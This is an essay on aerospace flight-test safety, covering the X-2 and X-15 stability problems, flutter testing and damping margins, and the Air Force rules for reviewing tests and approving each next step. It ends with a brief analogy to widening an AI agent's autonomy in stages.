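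Simulator runs at Mach 3 had shown that if the pilot tried to bank, the X-2 might stay level or roll the wrong way, and then go violently out of control. The aircraft flew at supersonic speed with its rudder locked, so the pilot had only the ailerons to control both roll and yaw.

The problem arises because ailerons can also turn the nose. Suppose that an aileron movement δ produces a direct roll aδ and an unwanted yaw bδ. The nose turns until the aircraft's stability in yaw, n, balances that effect, which leaves a sideslip of bδ/n. The sideslip then produces a roll in the opposite direction, with strength d for each degree. The net roll is

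δ(a − db/n)

The ailerons work in the intended direction only while na/(db) is greater than 1. At 1 they do nothing, and below 1 they roll the aircraft the wrong way. Day and his colleagues called this ratio the "control parameter". In the X-2, n fell when the aircraft flew faster or raised its nose to a steeper angle against the airflow. A turn requires more lift and therefore a steeper angle, so turning at high speed was the greatest danger.

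The engineers therefore told pilots to keep the nose low until they had slowed to Mach 2.4, and only then turn for home. If they began to lose control, they were to push the nose over until the load was close to zero. Everest, who had practised this in the simulator, slowed to Mach 2.2 before he turned. Weil (1961), a NASA engineer, later warned that flight data can be dangerously misleading without careful interpretation. Everest's success is a good example, because it showed that the X-2 could reach Mach 2.87 with its nose low, but not that it could turn at that speed.

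### Mel Apt's turn

Everest then moved to another post, and Captain Milburn "Mel" Apt took over the high-speed flights. The Air Force had agreed to hand the X-2 to NACA by 1 October 1956, and scheduled one last flight to reach the design speed of Mach 3. Apt made that flight, his first in the X-2, on 27 September.

Apt prepared for the flight with a briefing and a simulator session on 29 July, followed by several informal sessions between then and 24 September. He practised at speeds up to Mach 3, including how to recover from the control problem. Although he was new to rocket planes, he had flown many roll-coupling tests in the F-100A. Day doubts that inexperience contributed to the accident, because Apt flew the powered part of the flight exactly as planned. But the decision that mattered came after the engine stopped, and nobody could fully rehearse it in a simulator that most pilots distrusted.

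The rocket burned about 15 seconds longer than predicted. It took Apt to Mach 3.2, or 2,094 miles per hour, and left him several miles further from the dry lake than planned. He could turn at once, or he could first slow to Mach 2.4, as the engineers had told him to, which would take him still further from the lake. Day describes him as trapped but does not calculate whether he could still have glided home after slowing down, so Apt may have had more margin than he thought.

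Day's timeline, measured from the start of the instrument record, gives the result of his choice:

| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 158 | The rocket stops |
| 160 | Apt starts a left turn and gradually raises the nose |
| 170 | The nose is 5 degrees above the airflow; he applies right aileron, but the aircraft keeps rolling left |
| 177 | The roll rate passes the critical value of 1.35 radians (77 degrees) per second, and inertia coupling begins |
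| 178 | The nose pitches up to 20 degrees and the aircraft enters a spin |
| 186 | The aircraft pitches down and begins to spin upside down |
| about 220 | Apt separates the nose section, which served as an escape capsule |

The capsule's parachute opened, but Apt did not get out before the capsule hit the ground. *X-2 September 27, 1956*, an account by CLUI, a group that documents land use in the United States, adds that the ejection briefly knocked him unconscious.

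When engineers developed the film from the instruments, the traces looked just like those from the simulator. Day, who wrote the stability and control section of the official accident report, also included traces from Apt's practice runs. He had a personal stake in showing that the simulator had been right, but the match between the recorded flight and the earlier runs is strong evidence that it was. The engineers had predicted the failure correctly, told the pilot about it and taught him a way to avoid it.

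The plan still depended on two estimates being right. The engineers knew roughly when the aircraft would become uncontrollable, but they were wrong to expect that it would end its powered flight close enough to the lake for the pilot to wait before turning. Because the aircraft performed better than expected, the safe course of waiting looked impossible. The X-2's engine had a throttle, so a flight with a lower target speed might have kept that option open.

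Apt flew only Mach 0.33 faster than Everest's record, but Mach 0.8 faster than the last measurements of stability. The X-2 was stable even at Mach 3.2 while its nose stayed low. It went out of control after Apt raised the nose by a few degrees to turn, so the new speed was not the cause. A plot of the programme's top speeds alone would not have shown the fatal step.

The shortfall in control was also very small. Day later found in computer runs that jets producing less than 5 pounds of sideways thrust would have kept the X-2 controllable, even though it weighed more than 12,000 pounds.

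### Larger steps in the X-15

The North American X-15 made much larger gains in speed. Three of these rocket planes flew 199 times between June 1959 and October 1968. In 1961, Major Robert White set three speed records in eight months:

| Date | Mach number | Engine thrust |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | 4.43 | about half |
| 23 June | 5.27 | partial |
| 9 November | 6.04 | full |

The gaps between these records are 0.84 and 0.77, both more than twice the X-2's last step. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because other pilots flew at speeds between White's records, including Mach 4.95 in May and 5.74 in October. This Day in Aviation counts the Mach 6.04 flight as the programme's 45th and White's 11th. But the flight to Mach 4.43 was a single step of 0.93 from the X-15's previous fastest speed, Mach 3.50, reached a month earlier with weaker engines. That step was almost three times as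 large as the one on which Apt died.

By Day's measure, the X-15 was more prone to inertia coupling than the X-2. He compares aircraft by a ratio of their resistance to turning about different axes, in which a value closer to −1 means a greater tendency to inertia coupling. The X-2's ratio was −0.70 and the X-15's was −0.94, the worst of the six aircraft he lists. *The X-15 Project*, a first-hand account on the engineering history site ETHW, notes that the X-15's designers also had less flight data than they had expected, because the loss of the X-2 deprived them of measurements of stability and control at high speed.

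The margin of stability seems to explain the difference. An aircraft with a larger margin can go much further before it reaches a limit. A step is dangerous when it uses up most of the remaining margin, or when nobody knows how much remains. At Mach 2.87, the X-2 had little stability left in yaw, and engineers had not measured it above Mach 2.4, so a further Mach 0.33 was a large step. The X-15's designers had given it large tail surfaces above and below the fuselage because they feared that a slightly misaligned engine would push the nose sideways. It also had automatic dampers that opposed unwanted swings.

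Partial thrust also let the programme choose how fast White went on his first two record flights, because he had more power available than he used. Apt had burned all his fuel, so his top speed depended on how long it lasted. Day planned how the X-15 would lose height and speed on the way home, the part of the flight where Apt had got into trouble, and engineers on the ground could follow each flight as it happened.

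### The X-15's lower rudder

The X-15 had a dangerous limit too, and engineers found it in a simulator before pilots reached it in flight. Day was planning descents from above about 200,000 feet, which required the pilot to hold the nose at a steep angle as the aircraft re-entered thicker air. In the simulator, the X-15 was barely controllable during these descents with its dampers working and uncontrollable without them.

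Day traced the trouble to the lower rudder. At steep angles during the descent, the air under the fuselage made it more effective than the upper one, so any sideslip rolled the aircraft the wrong way. A pilot who moved the stick against the roll, as pilots normally do, made the swings larger. The designers had added the lower rudder to make the aircraft safer during the climb if the engine was misaligned, but that misalignment never appeared.

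Day first changed a number in the simulator to represent an X-15 without the lower rudder, and the problem went away. Wind-tunnel data for that arrangement were sparse, so the next step was a flight. On 4 October 1961, Captain Robert Rushworth tested the aircraft's stability without the lower rudder, flying to only Mach 4.3, well below the speed White had reached in June. Engineers spent the next 11 months collecting more wind-tunnel data and persuading managers. The X-15 then flew without the lower rudder on all 130 remaining flights after September 1962.

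In the meantime, pilots had prepared for a damper failure. Art Tweedy, an engineer at North American, found that sharp, well-timed taps on the stick could stop the swings. Some X-15 pilots learned his technique in the simulator and practised it in a modified F-100C that could imitate the X-15 in flight, but others never mastered it. Day compares it to juggling because a moment's distraction could ruin it. Removing the rudder was a much better solution than relying on that skill.

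The Space Shuttle shows how far knowledge can replace small steps. Apart from low-speed glides after release from a Boeing 747, its speed could not be raised gradually from flight to flight. Its first return from orbit, in 1981, took it through the whole range of speeds in one flight. Engineers had found that it would have the same reversed response to its controls as the X-2, and designed a computer system that used small rockets to prevent this. They also ran simulations with deliberately pessimistic aerodynamic figures. Most of their predictions agreed well with measurements from the first three orbital flights, although the yaw caused by the ailerons differed from the prediction at some speeds. This large step worked because the designers had allowed for errors in their predictions, but the crew had no earlier flight that could have exposed a serious mistake.

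### The death in the X-15 programme

The safety records alone can't prove that the X-15 team had the better method. One pilot died in the X-2's 13 rocket-powered flights, and one died in the X-15's 199 flights. Even if the X-2 had been as safe per flight as the X-15, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of a fatal accident in 13 flights. The traces from Apt's flight and Day's work on the lower rudder are better evidence, because they show what the engineers knew and how each danger arose.

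Major Michael Adams died on 15 November 1967, on the programme's 191st flight and his seventh in the X-15. His aircraft broke up after re-entering the atmosphere. He had flown just over 50 miles high, below the 67 miles that Walker had reached in 1963. His speed and altitude were both within the envelope that other pilots had already established.

NASA reports that investigators blamed the distraction of malfunctioning systems, combined with possible vertigo, a false sense of motion or position. Merlin, Bendrick and Holland (2012), in *Breaking the Mishap Chain*, class the accident among those with physiological causes. They argue more broadly that aircraft designers of the 1940s and 1950s paid little attention to how people and machines work together, beyond how an aircraft handles. Earlier flights to 67 miles had shown what the X-15 and its pilot could do when the pilot knew which way the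 aircraft was pointing, but not how much safety margin would remain if he became disoriented while his instruments were malfunctioning.

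## How test teams approach flutter speed without reaching it

Before the X-2's last flight, engineers had to estimate how much stability remained beyond their last measurement. Teams that test for flutter face the same problem, but they can reduce much of it to one quantity, damping, which is how fast a vibration dies away after a disturbance. Flutter begins at the speed where damping reaches zero, so a team can measure damping at safe speeds and estimate that speed.

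### How flutter starts

Every structure has natural patterns of vibration, called modes, each with its own shape and frequency. A wing, for example, can bend up and down or twist along its length. At low speed, both motions die away after a bump. Friction in the structure absorbs some of their energy, and the air absorbs more, because a wing moving upward meets the airflow at a shallower angle and loses some lift, which slows its upward motion.

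Twisting can reverse that effect, because a wing that twists nose-up gains lift. When bending and twisting have different frequencies, the extra lift pushes upward about as often when the wing is falling as when it is rising, so it adds little energy. But the air also acts like extra springs, which shift both frequencies as the aircraft speeds up. If the frequencies move close together, bending and twisting can combine into one motion in which the wing gains lift as it rises and loses lift as it falls, so the air pushes it the way it is already moving. At the flutter speed, the air supplies exactly as much energy in each cycle as damping removes, and slightly above that speed the vibration grows.

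Other parts of an aircraft can couple in the same way. In *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, the NASA engineer Kehoe (1995) traces the first recorded case of flutter to a Handley Page bomber in 1916. Its fuselage twisted while its two elevators, which could move independently, swung in opposite directions. The designers stopped the flutter by joining the elevators with a tube. Kehoe also reports flutter on home-built aircraft at only 55 miles per hour. Flutter does not always destroy the aircraft. The F-16, F-18 and F-111 vibrate steadily at a limited amplitude when they carry certain loads under their wings.

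### The required margin

US regulation 14 CFR 25.629 requires manufacturers of large transport aircraft to show that an aircraft would not flutter even at 15 percent above its design dive speed, the highest speed for which they design it. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) explains how they can comply.

The 15 percent margin applies to equivalent airspeed, which is the speed at sea level that would produce the same dynamic pressure. Dynamic pressure, the ½ρV² in the equation for lift, determines how strong the air forces are. It grows with the square of the speed, so at 15 percent above the dive speed it is 32 percent higher.

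Manufacturers must apply the margin both at constant altitude and at constant Mach number. An aircraft can raise its equivalent airspeed at constant Mach number only by flying lower, in denser air. Some of the required points therefore lie below sea level, so no aircraft can fly them.

Flight tests go only as far as a demonstrated dive speed. Beyond it, manufacturers rely on calculations, wind-tunnel models and ground tests. If the flights show that the calculations are accurate up to the dive speed, that is a good reason to trust the calculations a little beyond it.

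The margin used to be larger. In the mid-1940s, regulators introduced a safety factor of 1.2, based on research by the Army Air Corps. The 1931 rule had given no number and only prohibited "any signs of flutter or appreciable vibration". The FAA's *§ 4b.308 Flutter, deformation. and vibration* (2022) reproduces an older rule with the 1.2 factor. That rule accepted a smaller margin if the aircraft was unlikely to reach 1.2 times its dive speed and still had enough damping at the dive speed.

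Under the current rule, manufacturers must consider every combination of fuel and payload for which they want approval, as well as ice on the aircraft. They must also show that, within a somewhat smaller envelope, the aircraft would not flutter after a failure, unless that failure is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. The FAA advises designers to allow for repairs and repainting of control surfaces such as rudders, because added weight behind the hinge can cause flutter.

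### Prediction and ground tests

Engineers first build a computer model of the aircraft's mass, its stiffness and the air forces on it as it vibrates. They use it to calculate the frequency and damping of each vibration mode at increasing speeds. The predicted flutter speed is the lowest speed at which the damping of any mode reaches zero.

Engineers then check the structural part of the model with a ground vibration test. They rest the aircraft on soft supports so that its slow bouncing stays separate from the vibration of the structure. Machines shake the aircraft at a range of frequencies while sensors record how each part moves. The engineers compare the measured modes with the calculated ones and correct the model. The test does not measure the air forces, which they can check only in a wind tunnel or in flight.

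In the build-up that Meijer describes in Stoliker's handbook, the first test points are usually at high altitude, where dynamic pressure is lowest. Later points are faster or lower, and the steps between them should be smaller if damping falls rapidly or a predicted limit is near. The pilot must also hold each speed accurately, and the aircraft often carries special airspeed instruments to help with this. Near the edge of the envelope, he may fly slightly slower than planned but not faster.

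### Shaking the aircraft in flight

Test pilots once checked for flutter by flying to the maximum speed and seeing whether the aircraft survived. In 1935, the German engineer Von Schlippe introduced a safer method. He made the aircraft vibrate at its natural frequencies, raised the speed in steps and plotted the size of the response at each step. If the same push produced a larger response, damping was falling.

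The method worked on several German aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during tests. Kehoe gives weak excitation and poor recording equipment as the probable causes. American engineers tried the same approach on a Cessna AT-8 in November 1941 and narrowly avoided destructive flutter.

Modern teams still have to shake the aircraft, because they can't measure the damping of a mode that is barely moving. The simplest way is for the pilot to tap the controls. Teams have also used motors that oscillate the control surfaces, spinning off-centre weights, moving vanes on the wing tips, and small rockets or explosive charges nicknamed "bonkers". Natural turbulence needs no equipment, but it often shakes the structure too gently. Engineers on the B-58 bomber found they needed at least three to four times as much excitation as turbulence provided.

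Weak excitation can miss flutter. In a 1950s test, a pilot tapped the rudder and got no flutter, but small rockets then set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986, a Transavia PL12/T-400, a small aircraft with twin tail booms, passed its first flutter tests, which relied on control taps and turbulence for excitation. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. A flight without flutter is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the team knows that it shook the critical mode hard enough.

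### How to calculate damping

A lightly damped vibration shrinks by about the same proportion in every cycle. If its amplitude falls from x₀ to xₙ over n cycles, the logarithmic decrement δ is

δ = (1/n) ln(x₀/xₙ)

The damping ratio ζ compares the actual damping with the smallest amount that would prevent any oscillation:

ζ = δ / √(4π² + δ²)

When damping is light, the damping ratio ζ is almost exactly δ divided by 2π. If the amplitude of a wing's vibration halves in three cycles, δ is ln 2 divided by 3, or about 0.231, and ζ is about 0.037. Both are zero if the amplitude stays the same and negative if it grows.

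Flutter engineers also use a damping coefficient, g, which is twice the damping ratio. According to Meijer, a 1993 US military specification requires a 15 percent speed margin and a g of at least 0.03 at every speed up to the design limit. A g of 0.03 corresponds to a damping ratio of 0.015, at which a vibration's amplitude takes just over seven cycles to halve. The wing in the example has a g of about 0.073, well above the minimum.

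The FAA requires flight tests of civil aircraft to show a "proper margin of damping", as the regulation is worded on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations. It deliberately sets no minimum value. The tests must also show that damping does not fall sharply as the aircraft nears its demonstrated dive speed. This trend can matter more than any single damping value.

### Four readings and a decision

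The following readings are from an invented example, a military aircraft with a design limit speed of 400 knots. Its engineers have calculated that it will flutter at about 520 knots, above the 460 knots that the 15 percent margin requires.

| Equivalent airspeed in knots | Cycles for the vibration to halve | Measured damping ratio | Calculated damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 3.0 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
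| 310 | 3.2 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 340 | 3.7 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| 370 | 5.0 | 0.022 | 0.031 |

The next planned point is 400 knots. All four measured ratios are above the military minimum of 0.015, and the pilot may have noticed nothing unusual. The best-fit straight line through the measurements reaches zero at about 511 knots, which seems to confirm the calculation.

Damping falls by 0.002 at the first speed step, 0.005 at the second and 0.008 at the third. A straight line through the last two readings reaches zero at about 452 knots. A curve that follows the growing drops reaches zero at about 424 knots and gives a damping ratio of only 0.011 at 400 knots.

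The team should not fly the 400-knot point. Damping there would probably be below the minimum, and the reading at 370 knots already differs too much from the calculated value. Under Meijer's rule, the tests stop until somebody explains the difference. If the engineers find the cause and correct the model, they might approve a smaller step to 380 knots, where the curve gives a damping ratio of about 0.019.

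If the aircraft flutters at 424 knots, a 15 percent margin allows a limit speed of only about 369 knots, slightly below the speed it has already flown. The manufacturer would have to accept a lower limit or change the structure.

Small differences between readings can change these estimates a lot. If the last ratio were 0.024 instead of 0.022, the line through the last two points would reach zero at 490 knots instead of 452. The vibration at the last point would halve in 4.6 cycles instead of 5.0, and noise in the signal could easily hide that difference.

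### When damping falls late

Kehoe gives several reasons why flutter testing remained hazardous even with much better instruments. A team often has to fly close to the flutter speed before it can detect the danger. Damping at lower speeds is a poor guide to damping at higher ones, and an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots.

When flutter develops gradually, a team has time to act. In tests of a KC-135 tanker with upturned wing tips, two vibration modes at 2.6 and 3.0 hertz slowly coupled as the speed rose. The engineers saw the damping fall and stopped in time. If damping collapses between two test points, the pilot may still be accelerating while the engineers have only raw sensor signals to watch.

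Those signals can still contain a warning. Meijer tells engineers to be extremely careful if the vibration becomes smoother and more regular from one test point to the next. Many small disturbances normally produce an untidy trace, but as one mode loses damping, it vibrates for longer after each disturbance and begins to dominate the others.

### Five methods on a wing that fluttered

In most flutter tests, engineers never learn how accurate their predictions were, because the aircraft stays below the flutter speed. Lind's *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (2003) evaluated prediction methods using a rare case in which the flutter speed was known. NASA had built a wing, 18 inches long and weighing 2.66 pounds, to flutter at a speed that an F-15 fighter could reach, and mounted it on one. Because the wing was meant to flutter, its designers used light materials such as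 fibreglass and foam for safety. After 21 test points on four flights, flutter destroyed the wing at about 460 knots equivalent airspeed.

The wing's damping showed no trend toward instability until the speed was near 350 knots, about three quarters of the flutter speed. Below that speed, no curve through the damping values could have predicted flutter. Six of the 21 test points, most of them at low speed, also gave no usable damping value for the bending mode because it did not respond well enough.

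Lind compared four methods that rely only on flight data with one that also uses a theoretical model. The simplest data-based method extrapolates damping, as in the invented example. Another looks at the overall shape of the decaying vibration, and a third fits a statistical model to the wing's response to turbulence. The fourth, by Zimmerman and Weissenburger, combines the frequencies and decay rates of two modes into one number, F. When damping is light and the frequencies are not too close, their formula reduces to approximately

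F ≈ (ω₂² − ω₁²)² β₁β₂ / (β₁ + β₂)²

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the frequencies of the modes, and β₁ and β₂ are their decay rates. F reaches zero when either mode stops decaying, but it also shrinks as the frequencies converge. If two modes move from 14 and 22 hertz to 16 and 20 hertz, F drops to a quarter of its value even if neither has lost any damping. F can therefore give an earlier warning than damping alone, though probably not on Lind's wing, whose frequencies stayed apart until it was very close to flutter.

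The flutterometer is the method that uses a theoretical model. It compares the model's predicted response with the response measured by sensors, then adds enough uncertainty to the model to cover the difference. The result is a range of possible wings. It estimates the flutter speed as the highest speed at which every wing in that range would still be stable. This is a worst-case estimate, whereas the data-based methods try to find the exact speed.

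Lind first applied each method separately to the measurements at each Mach number. The table gives some of the predicted flutter speeds in feet per second:

| Mach number | Damping extrapolation | Zimmerman and Weissenburger | Flutterometer | True flutter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | no valid answer | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | no valid answer | 697 | 705 |
| 0.65 | no valid answer | no valid answer | 741 | 749 |
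| 0.70 | 780 | no valid answer | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | no valid answer | 843 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 852 | 871 |

At Mach 0.65, the turbulence method predicted a flutter speed of 2,867 feet per second, nearly four times the true speed. The flutterometer's estimates were always slightly low, which is the safe direction. At Mach 0.80, damping extrapolation was closer but overestimated the flutter speed by 11 feet per second.

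The comparison somewhat favours the flutterometer. The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, so the "true" speeds in the other rows come partly from a theoretical model, and the flutterometer also depends on a theoretical model. Lind had also helped to invent the flutterometer.

Lind also combined the data from all Mach numbers, as a team might during a real programme. Below 350 knots, the data-based predictions were scattered and showed no reliable trend. With data from faster points, all four methods converged on about 460 knots. The flutterometer's estimate dropped a little after the first test point and then stayed the same. It remained conservative because Lind's version widened the uncertainty around the model but never corrected the model.

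Lind therefore recommends starting with the flutterometer, which gives a cautious limit from the first flight, and relying more on the data-based methods as the aircraft nears that limit. This seems sensible, but the evidence comes from one small wing. The cautious estimate also depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. In the combined analysis, Lind had to assume that the model's errors were similar across Mach numbers, and he calls his results valid only for this limited range of subsonic flight.

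### Past the flutter speed in the X-56A

NASA later flew an aircraft past its flutter speed on purpose, in 2018 and 2019. The aircraft, the X-56A, was remotely piloted, had a 28-foot wingspan and weighed no more than 525 pounds. Long, flexible wings can save fuel, but they may flutter at speeds an aircraft needs to fly. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes how a computer suppressed flutter by moving the control surfaces on the wings. NASA flew the second of two X-56As. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had already lost the first on its first take-off with flexible wings.

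The X-56A had no tail, and its flutter involved the whole aircraft. As the nose pitched up, the wings bent up with it. The pitching frequency rose with speed until, at about 100 knots, it was close to the bending frequency. One of the two modes then lost damping while the other gained it. Without help from the computer, flutter began at 111 knots with low fuel and at 114 knots with more. The engineers' model had correctly predicted which two modes would couple.

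NASA raised the speed in 10-knot steps, then in 5-knot steps once the aircraft was within 10 knots of the estimated flutter speed. At each new speed, the outer control surfaces moved for a quarter of a second, and engineers estimated the damping ratio from the response. The ratio had to exceed 0.04 before testing could continue. The pilot then checked how the aircraft handled. After the flight, engineers calculated how much error the control system could tolerate before becoming unstable, and retuned the system if that margin was too small or likely to become so at the next speed.

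The team also used Zimmerman and Weissenburger's method to predict the flutter speed. The first predictions, from low-speed data, were far off. When the aircraft was 10 knots below its flutter speed, the prediction was within 1 knot. This is the pattern Lind found, here on a larger aircraft with a different kind of flutter.

The X-56A eventually reached 120 knots, 6 to 9 knots beyond the start of flutter. Engineers' damping measurements showed that the aircraft was stable with the computer active, but not how dangerous it would be if the computer stopped. To find out, they set the aircraft vibrating and briefly froze all its control surfaces. They began below the flutter speed and froze the surfaces for one vibration cycle, later extending this to three or four. At about 2 knots past the flutter speed, the vibration was approaching the test limits by the third cycle. The team did not repeat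 the test at higher speeds.

Near and above the flutter speed, the nose of the controlled aircraft kept moving up and down slightly. The motors that moved the control surfaces did not respond to very small commands, so the vibration grew until it was large enough for them to respond.

Active control widened the envelope, but it made safety depend on the computer, the sensors and the motors. The FAA tells manufacturers of large civil aircraft to consider any single failure in such a system. NASA could accept more risk because nobody was on board, but it still stayed well below the speed at which it expected a second kind of flutter. Flight data suggested that this flutter, which couples wing bending and twisting, would begin between 138 and 144 knots.

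### Why small steps are informative

Staged flutter tests work because engineers have a physical model, only a few continuous variables to change, and a measurable warning sign before failure. One could check for the same conditions in other staged processes, including widening an AI agent's autonomy.

Engineers compare each measurement with the model's prediction. In the invented example, a damping ratio of 0.022 was safe in itself and was a reason to stop only because the engineers had calculated 0.031. Without a model, they could only have recorded a fourth successful flight. They also use the model to choose which modes to shake and where to put the sensors.

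Speed, altitude and fuel change smoothly, so a team can learn about conditions it has not flown. An aircraft that is well damped at 300 and 310 knots, for example, is very likely to be well damped at 305. Swapping one bomb for another under a wing is a discrete change, so the team cannot interpolate in the same way. Meijer notes that flutter studies of military aircraft often continue long after the first flight tests, because new loads can change the flutter speed considerably. Engineers must also consider partial bomb releases and fuel tanks that fail to empty. There are soon too many combinations to test each one in flight, so the team must use its model to choose the worst cases.

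The warning sign has to appear early enough for the team to act on it. Damping in Lind's wing showed no warning until about 110 knots below flutter speed, which was early enough for steps of 10 or 20 knots. If damping starts to fall only 20 knots below flutter speed, a team taking 30-knot steps can go from a normal reading to a broken wing in one step. Whether a step is small enough depends on the speed range over which the warning appears, and the team may not know that range until it has seen the warning.

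## Who can stop a flight test and who approves the next step

In the invented flutter test, the reading at 370 knots was safe but gave the team good reason not to fly the next point. A pilot who has felt nothing unusual, or a manager with a delivery date to meet, might want to fly it anyway. Under written rules at Edwards, the test team can halt a test immediately, but after a halt for safety, only the commander who approved the test, or someone more senior, can let it resume.

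### The team, the board and the commander

The Air Force Test Center's *Test Safety Review Policy* (2022) sets the rules its units must follow, and Demsher's handbook explains how the test wing at Edwards applies them. The test team writes a test plan and a safety plan. An independent safety review board examines both and assigns a risk level. A commander then accepts that risk or refuses to let the test go ahead.

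A reviewer counts as independent if the test's outcome would not directly affect their finances, professional standing or reputation, and if they were not directly responsible for the plans. The board normally has at least a chair, a technical expert and someone who has flown or operated similar tests. The chair must be a government employee, must not answer to the organisation running the test, and must be able to speak directly to the commander. Demsher advises against choosing reviewers from the main contractor, because their employer has money at stake.

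The reviewers' independence is limited. Someone who helped with the safety plan, or who will take part in the test, can still serve as a reviewer. For medium- or high-risk tests, reviewers should come from outside the test unit, but they may work on the same base and later need that unit's members to review their own tests.

Under the rules, the board cannot force the team to change its plan, and the commander cannot change the risk level the board has set. The commander should normally stay away from the board's meeting, since a senior officer who wants the test to happen could sway the assessment just by being there. A reviewer who disagrees with the result may not refuse to sign in protest, but instead writes down the objection, which the commander must read before approving the test.

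In the handbook's ideal schedule, the team requests a review 40 days before the test starts, and the board meets 12 days later. Urgent programmes can shorten the schedule but may not skip any of the reviews.

### One hazard on the form

The team fills in a test hazard analysis for each hazard that a test creates or makes worse, listing its causes, the measures against it and the emergency actions. A bird strike doesn't usually need an analysis, because it can happen on any flight, but it might if the test kept the aircraft unusually low for a long time.

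Suppose that the engineers in the flutter example trace the low damping to a wing attachment that is less stiff than in their model. They correct the model and propose a test point at 380 knots, where they now expect a damping ratio of 0.019. Their form might contain these entries:

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Wing flutter above 370 knots |
| Causes | The attachment is even less stiff than the corrected model assumes; the pilot overshoots the planned speed; the shaking is too weak to show that damping has fallen |
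| Effects | The wing breaks off and the crew dies |
| Controls | The team shall fly the 380-knot point before any faster one. The pilot shall not exceed the planned speed. After each point, the flutter engineer shall confirm that the wing responded strongly enough to measure, and shall calculate the damping ratio. If the ratio is below 0.017, the test director shall end the flight. |
| Emergency actions | If the vibration grows, the flutter engineer shall call for the pilot to stop. The pilot shall close the throttle and climb gently to lose speed. If the wing fails, the crew shall eject. |
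| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Probability | Between 0.1 and 1 percent |

The repeated "shall" follows the handbook. Demsher tells authors to avoid "should", which leaves room for choice, and to specify who will act, when and how often. An entry like "damping shall be monitored" would be too vague, because everyone in the room could assume somebody else was doing it.

The Air Force Test Center also ranks the kinds of hazard control. The best is to remove the hazard by redesigning the aircraft or not flying the test. A safer test method, such as a build-up, ranks second, and safety devices, such as a spin-recovery parachute, rank third. Warnings and live monitoring rank fourth, and procedures and training rank last. Every control on this form except the build-up belongs to the bottom two groups. Stiffening the wing attachment would be better than any of them, and a good reviewer would ask why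 the team had not done that.

### From a hazard to a signature

Severity and probability together determine the risk level. Catastrophic mishaps are those in Class A, such as a death, the loss of an aircraft, or a mishap that meets the cost threshold, now $2.5 million. Critical mishaps cost at least $600,000 or cause severe injuries, and marginal ones cost at least $60,000 or cause minor injuries. The team and the board judge severity and probability assuming that all the controls are in place.

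| Chance of a mishap during the test | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | High | High | Medium | Low |
| 1% to 10% | High | High | Medium | Low |
| 0.1% to 1% | High | Medium | Low | Negligible |
| One in a million to 0.1% | Medium | Low | Negligible | Negligible |
| Under one in a million | Low | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

A test that could kill someone is high-risk unless the chance of a death is below one in a thousand, and low-risk only if that chance is below one in a million. The flutter test is therefore high-risk.

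A squadron commander can approve a low-risk test, and a group commander, one level up, can approve a medium-risk one. High-risk tests need approval from the commander of the Air Force Test Center, who has currently delegated that authority to the commander of the test wing at Edwards, but not to the wing commander's deputy. Approval must be explicit, so a team cannot start flying just because nobody objected to its plan.

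The percentages look more precise than they are. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a crash is below one in a thousand, a team would need about 3,000 similar tests without a crash. Demsher acknowledges that test programmes can rarely calculate meaningful probabilities, because their systems are new and unproven, and tells reviewers to rely mainly on verbal descriptions. Under one of these descriptions, a test belongs in the 1 to 10 percent range if it is at the design limits or resembles a test that nearly ended in a mishap.

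Boards thus choose between "high" and "medium" largely from experience, and two competent boards could disagree. But the choice determines how senior the person accepting the risk must be. A more senior person is further from the test team's daily work and probably has less to lose from a delay, though a wing commander also has programmes to deliver.

The Air Force Test Center lets a team lower the risk rating of a flutter point and treat it as ordinary if analysis clearly shows a comfortable margin, especially if earlier tests have confirmed the model. If predictions are missing or doubtful, the build-up may need smaller steps. In the invented example, the model has just been wrong, so the team could hardly use it to argue for a lower rating at 380 knots. It could reasonably argue for one on repeat flights below 310 knots, where measurements matched predictions. One plan can contain points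 at different risk levels, with a different commander approving each group.

The board must rate the whole test at least as risky as its worst single hazard, and may rate it higher. Ten separate hazards, each with a 0.05 percent chance of destroying the aircraft, would each be medium-risk, but together they give a chance of about 0.5 percent, which is high-risk. Reviewers must also consider how complicated the test is and whether it may have dangers nobody has thought of.

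### Fresh approval after a surprise

An approval covers the test as the team described it. If the team wants to fly beyond the approved conditions, finds a new hazard or changes one of the safety controls, it normally needs another independent review and signature. The approval also covers the order of the test points. A team may reorder the day's test cards to suit the weather, but it may not move a more hazardous point ahead of one meant to prepare for it.

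Changes to the aircraft can have the same effect. Demsher gives the example of an ejection seat that turns out to be more likely to injure the crew than engineers had thought. Any hazard analysis that relied on safe ejection is then too optimistic, and the team has to reassess it even though the test has not changed.

If good results suggest that a high-risk test is now only medium-risk, the commander who approves high-risk tests must agree to lower the risk level. A group commander cannot take over a test by deciding that it has become safer. Lower-ranking commanders can approve smaller changes. For example, a squadron commander can usually approve an extra test point between two existing ones because it makes the build-up more gradual.

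The team suspends the test when an unexpected event occurs, such as damage, a reading beyond a safety limit, a hazard that occurs more often than predicted, a control that fails, or results worse than the analysis predicted. It then consults a safety officer from outside the project, who decides whether it qualifies as an unexpected event. If it does, the related test points stay on hold while the team works out what happened and writes a plan for resuming. Unrelated points can continue if both the team and the safety officer agree.

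This makes it mandatory to stop at an unexplained result, as Meijer advised. Under today's rules, Walker could not have gone straight on to his second roll in the X-3.

The rule is weaker when results are better than predicted. The list mentions only "unfavorable" departures from prediction, although it is not meant to be complete. But an error that makes the model underestimate damping at one speed might make it overestimate damping at the next.

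Teams must also review a safety plan at least every three years, even if nothing has gone wrong, and they lose permission to test if they miss the deadline. Demsher gives complacency as one reason for the reviews, particularly on low-risk projects, where people may stop thinking about the hazards.

### The X-15 range and the control room

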